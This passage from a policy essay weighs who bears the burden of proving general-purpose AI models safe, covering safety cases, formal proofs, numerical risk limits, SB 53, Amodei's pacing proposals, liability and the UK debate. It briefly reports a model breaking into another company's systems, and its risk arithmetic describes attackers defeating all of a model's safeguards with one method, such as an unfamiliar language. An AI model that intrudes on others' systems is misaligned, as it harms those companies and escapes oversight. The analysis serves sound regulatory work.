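Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the approach more broadly. The company and national frameworks they examined in 2024 relied on weak evidence such as red teaming and mostly tried to fix the model by adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They also point out that hazards lie in a system's surroundings. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. Developers of general-purpose models don't know where customers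 will use them, so they can't complete the hazard analysis. They can support limited claims about the model, but each deployer has to finish the case for its own use.

Safety cases may also create false confidence, since the company that writes one wants it to succeed. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. One inexpensive precaution would be to pay a second team only for finding doubts that the first team missed.

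### What a mathematical proof could add

A proof could remove some doubts altogether. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach that requires a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world.

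Engineers might prove that a drone's guidance system keeps it inside a block of airspace in any wind up to 60 km/h. The proof covers every wind pattern within that limit, which no finite set of tests can do. But its world model assumes that the wind never exceeds 60 km/h, so the proof doesn't apply to a gust of 80 km/h. The drone could also hit a hot-air balloon that drifts into the block and still meet the specification, which only requires it to stay inside.

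Even if the proof is certain, confidence in safety still depends on the world model and the specification. If engineers are 95% confident that the world model will hold and 95% confident that the specification rules out every serious harm, their overall confidence could be as low as 90%.

Experience in aviation suggests that the safety requirements themselves are the part to worry about. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the design hadn't dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor, so proving that the software met its requirements wouldn't have prevented the crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight steps in assuring a critical system and find only three of them in the proposal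 by Dalrymple and colleagues. The missing steps include hazard analysis and checking the safety requirements against the hazards.

Verifying a large model directly is still far too hard. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* instead recommends proving properties of smaller parts, such as a simple backup controller. Each part has a contract that lists the conditions it needs and what it should deliver under them. If those conditions aren't met, the part reports that its output is unreliable.

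This helps with unfamiliar situations that a sensor can detect. For example, a drone can measure the wind and land before the wind reaches 60 km/h. But it can't detect that somebody left a hazard, such as balloons, out of the safety case. AI is making proofs much easier to write, but people still have to decide what to prove.

### Four standards of proof

The choice of who bears the burden of proof decides many cases before anyone examines the model, because that side loses when evidence is missing. Without enough evidence either way, a model stays off the market if its developer has to show that it is safe, but stays on sale if a regulator or an injured customer has to show that it is unsafe.

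| Standard | What the developer must show | Who decides what is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | The risk is below a set figure | The lawmaker, in advance |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Further precautions would cost far more than they are worth | A regulator or court, case by case |
| A convincing case | The system is safe enough for the stated use | A regulator, before release |
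| Disclosure | What it did and what it found | Customers and the public |

A numerical limit looks like the strictest standard. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if a model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. By the rule of three, showing that a model is below this limit through observation alone would take 30 million years without such an event, so a developer has to estimate the probability from its component parts.

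Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, and each attempt must get past three safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, the yearly risk of a successful attack is 100 × 0.001³, or one in ten million. But if one attempt in 10,000 uses a method that defeats all three safeguards, such as a language that none of them handles well, the yearly risk is about 1%, which is 100,000 times higher. The lower estimate is therefore only as reliable as the claim that no such method exists. Numerical limits work well for common failures, which developers can count, but badly for catastrophes in new situations.

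British safety law often requires companies to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". Courts take this to mean that a company must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose having a person approve an AI agent's deletions costs $200,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $50 million loss from 1% to 0.2%. The expected saving is $400,000 a year, so the company must adopt the precaution. If the chance falls only from 0.1% to 0.02%, the expected saving is $40,000, and lawyers could argue about whether a cost of five times the saving is grossly disproportionate.

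Requiring developers to take every reasonable precaution suits unfamiliar situations better than setting a numerical limit on risk, because some precautions, such as backups and spending caps, reduce the damage whatever goes wrong. A regulator can require them without knowing the total risk. But a system can remain very dangerous after its developer has taken all reasonable precautions, so the law also needs a level of danger above which it prohibits a system.

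A regulator that has to be convinced can decide when the proof is enough. It can also ask what the developer left out, which is not possible with a formula. But it needs staff who understand the models well enough to find the gaps, and an agency with 20 specialists would struggle against companies that employ thousands. The agency might approve weak cases because they are long, or reject good ones because nobody gets blamed for a delay.

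Disclosure requires the least proof. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, recommended an approach of "trust but verify". *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, quotes the report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and its example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding of the evidence. ARI thinks that without outside verification the state will be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right for unfamiliar situations in particular, since a developer can honestly disclose every test it ran without showing how its system would behave in situations it didn't test.

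### Collecting evidence or acting now

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may be too late to prevent serious harm if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a way out, because the law lets companies choose their own safety practices but requires them to produce evidence that the state can check and use to write better rules.

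Collecting evidence first is a good approach as long as the harms arrive gradually and somebody acts on the evidence. But a law that only collects evidence gives lawmakers a reason to keep collecting it. It would help to decide in advance what would trigger stricter rules, such as a model breaking into another company's systems, which has now happened. The Carnegie report says SB 53 shouldn't be the last word and notes that once-hypothetical risks are now documented.

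Anthropic's Dario Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company at first supported only transparency because nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for regulation like that for aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a release if the results were bad enough, with protections against political favouritism.

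Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

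Outside testing and a power to block models would put more of the burden on developers. They work well for the four named risks, because testers know roughly what to look for. They work less well for a danger that nobody has named, and a regulator whose powers cover only those four risks couldn't block a model over a different one.

The waiting period is more interesting for this problem because it doesn't require anyone to know what is wrong. Suppose each model takes 120 days to help build its successor. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days. If AI later cuts the work to 30 days, the cycle would take 120 days with the same wait, but only 44 days with a 14-day wait. A fixed wait therefore matters most when progress is fastest and evaluators have the least time.

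Waiting produces no evidence by itself, though, so its value depends on the quality of the tests done in the meantime. Suppose, using invented figures, that a wait delays benefits worth $5 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If testing during the wait would catch one in five catastrophes, the wait is worthwhile only if the chance of a catastrophe is above 2.5%. If testing would catch half of them, the threshold falls to 1%.

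Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) connects the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, so extra time can be useful. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a good argument for a law, because a company that waits 90 days alone could lose much of its lead.

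Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong, a company could satisfy all five parts of the law and still build something it can't control. A law that demanded a safety case would at least make the company defend the assertion.

Other proposals also go beyond disclosure. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs. OpenAI's leaders have said that labs should prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). That requirement would put the burden of proof on developers even before training, when there is no model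 to test.

### Liability and insurance

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, would rely on the courts and the market. In September 2026 he argued that product liability already disciplines AI companies and that they should stop asking for an approval process to replace it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Constantin adds that from 9 December 2026 the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability. An injured person must then show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

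Liability avoids much of the evidence dilemma. Nobody has to predict an unfamiliar situation, because a court looks at what happened. Liability also gives the company that knows most about the model a reason to search for failures that no regulator has thought of. For a bad tax answer or a mistaken payment, liability may well be better than an approval process.

Liability leaves two large gaps. Under the EU's rules, a company can generally escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although countries can restrict this defence. Failures in unfamiliar situations come close to fitting that description. A company also can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose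 only $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only about a twentieth of what the risk would justify on preventing the damage.

Compulsory insurance could narrow the second gap. An insurer that might have to pay has a reason to inspect the developer, and a higher premium would make a risky release more expensive. But insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and there are none for an event that has never happened. They would probably exclude such events or cap what they pay, leaving the public to bear the remaining losses.

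Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and doesn't think complying with an AI law should protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the plan, agrees on this point. The combination is sensible because a developer that has passed every required test could still be sued, and so would have a reason to look for failures the tests missed.

### Regulatory capture and access to models

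*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Sacks has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, an industry's use of rules to serve its own interests. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) makes the commercial version of this argument, that Anthropic can't afford for AI to stop being an effective oligopoly.

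The concern that safety case requirements could favor established companies is reasonable. A $10 million safety case would cost a company with $100 billion in annual revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $100 million 10%. A waiting period that applies to everyone also keeps the companies in their current order. The people who know enough to write the rules often have ties to the industry. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

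But the charge is about who benefits, and a rule that benefits Anthropic can also prevent a disaster. Lawmakers can deal with much of the problem by exempting small developers whose models are well behind the frontier, having people without a stake in the companies write the criteria, and publishing the reasons for every refusal. Sacks's argument also provides no way to handle harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

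The British government has a different objection, that no one country could pass an AI law. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed what British AI law lacks, including a definition of acceptable risk, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop dangerous systems. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. He did so after a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026).

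Reynolds told the BBC that the most advanced models come from the United States first and then from China. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying it would be "counterproductive" if a British law led companies to withhold them. Without the best models, hospitals might miss illnesses that those models would have caught, and British companies would have weaker tools for defending themselves against hackers.

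Still, developers didn't leave the EU when its duties for general-purpose models took effect in 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice. Britain has less leverage, with under a sixth of the EU's population. But it could require developers to hand over the safety reports they already prepare for Brussels and California, which would take very little extra work. It could also make British deployers write the part of the safety case that covers their own use, as it already does, in a different form, for self-driving cars. Neither step would give Britain control over how companies train models abroad, and Reynolds is right that one country can't do much about that alone.

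### When nobody can prove it

For many uses of a general-purpose model, no one will be able to show that it behaves well in every situation that might arise. A single default rule for all these uses would either ban useful products or allow dangerous ones. It would be better for the default to depend on whether people could repair the damage from a failure.

If a model's mistakes would be small and reversible, the developer should be free to release it, provided the developer discloses what it tested and pays for any harm the model causes. The wholesaler's own money is at stake in its invoices, so it can reasonably decide for itself that 67% confidence is enough.

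If a mistake could seriously hurt other people but somebody could stop the system quickly, the developer and deployer should first have to make the case for a narrow use, which they could widen as evidence comes in. The regulator should need only a credible, unanswered doubt to halt the expansion, because proof that the system is unsafe may not exist until someone has been hurt.

If a failure could kill many people, or if the developer wants to publish the weights and so can't recall the model, the burden of proof should be entirely on the developer. If the developer can't make a convincing case, it should not release the model. This will sometimes keep a harmless and valuable model from the public. To limit that loss, the regulator should have to name the doubt it finds decisive and the evidence that would resolve it, and reconsider whenever the developer supplies that evidence.
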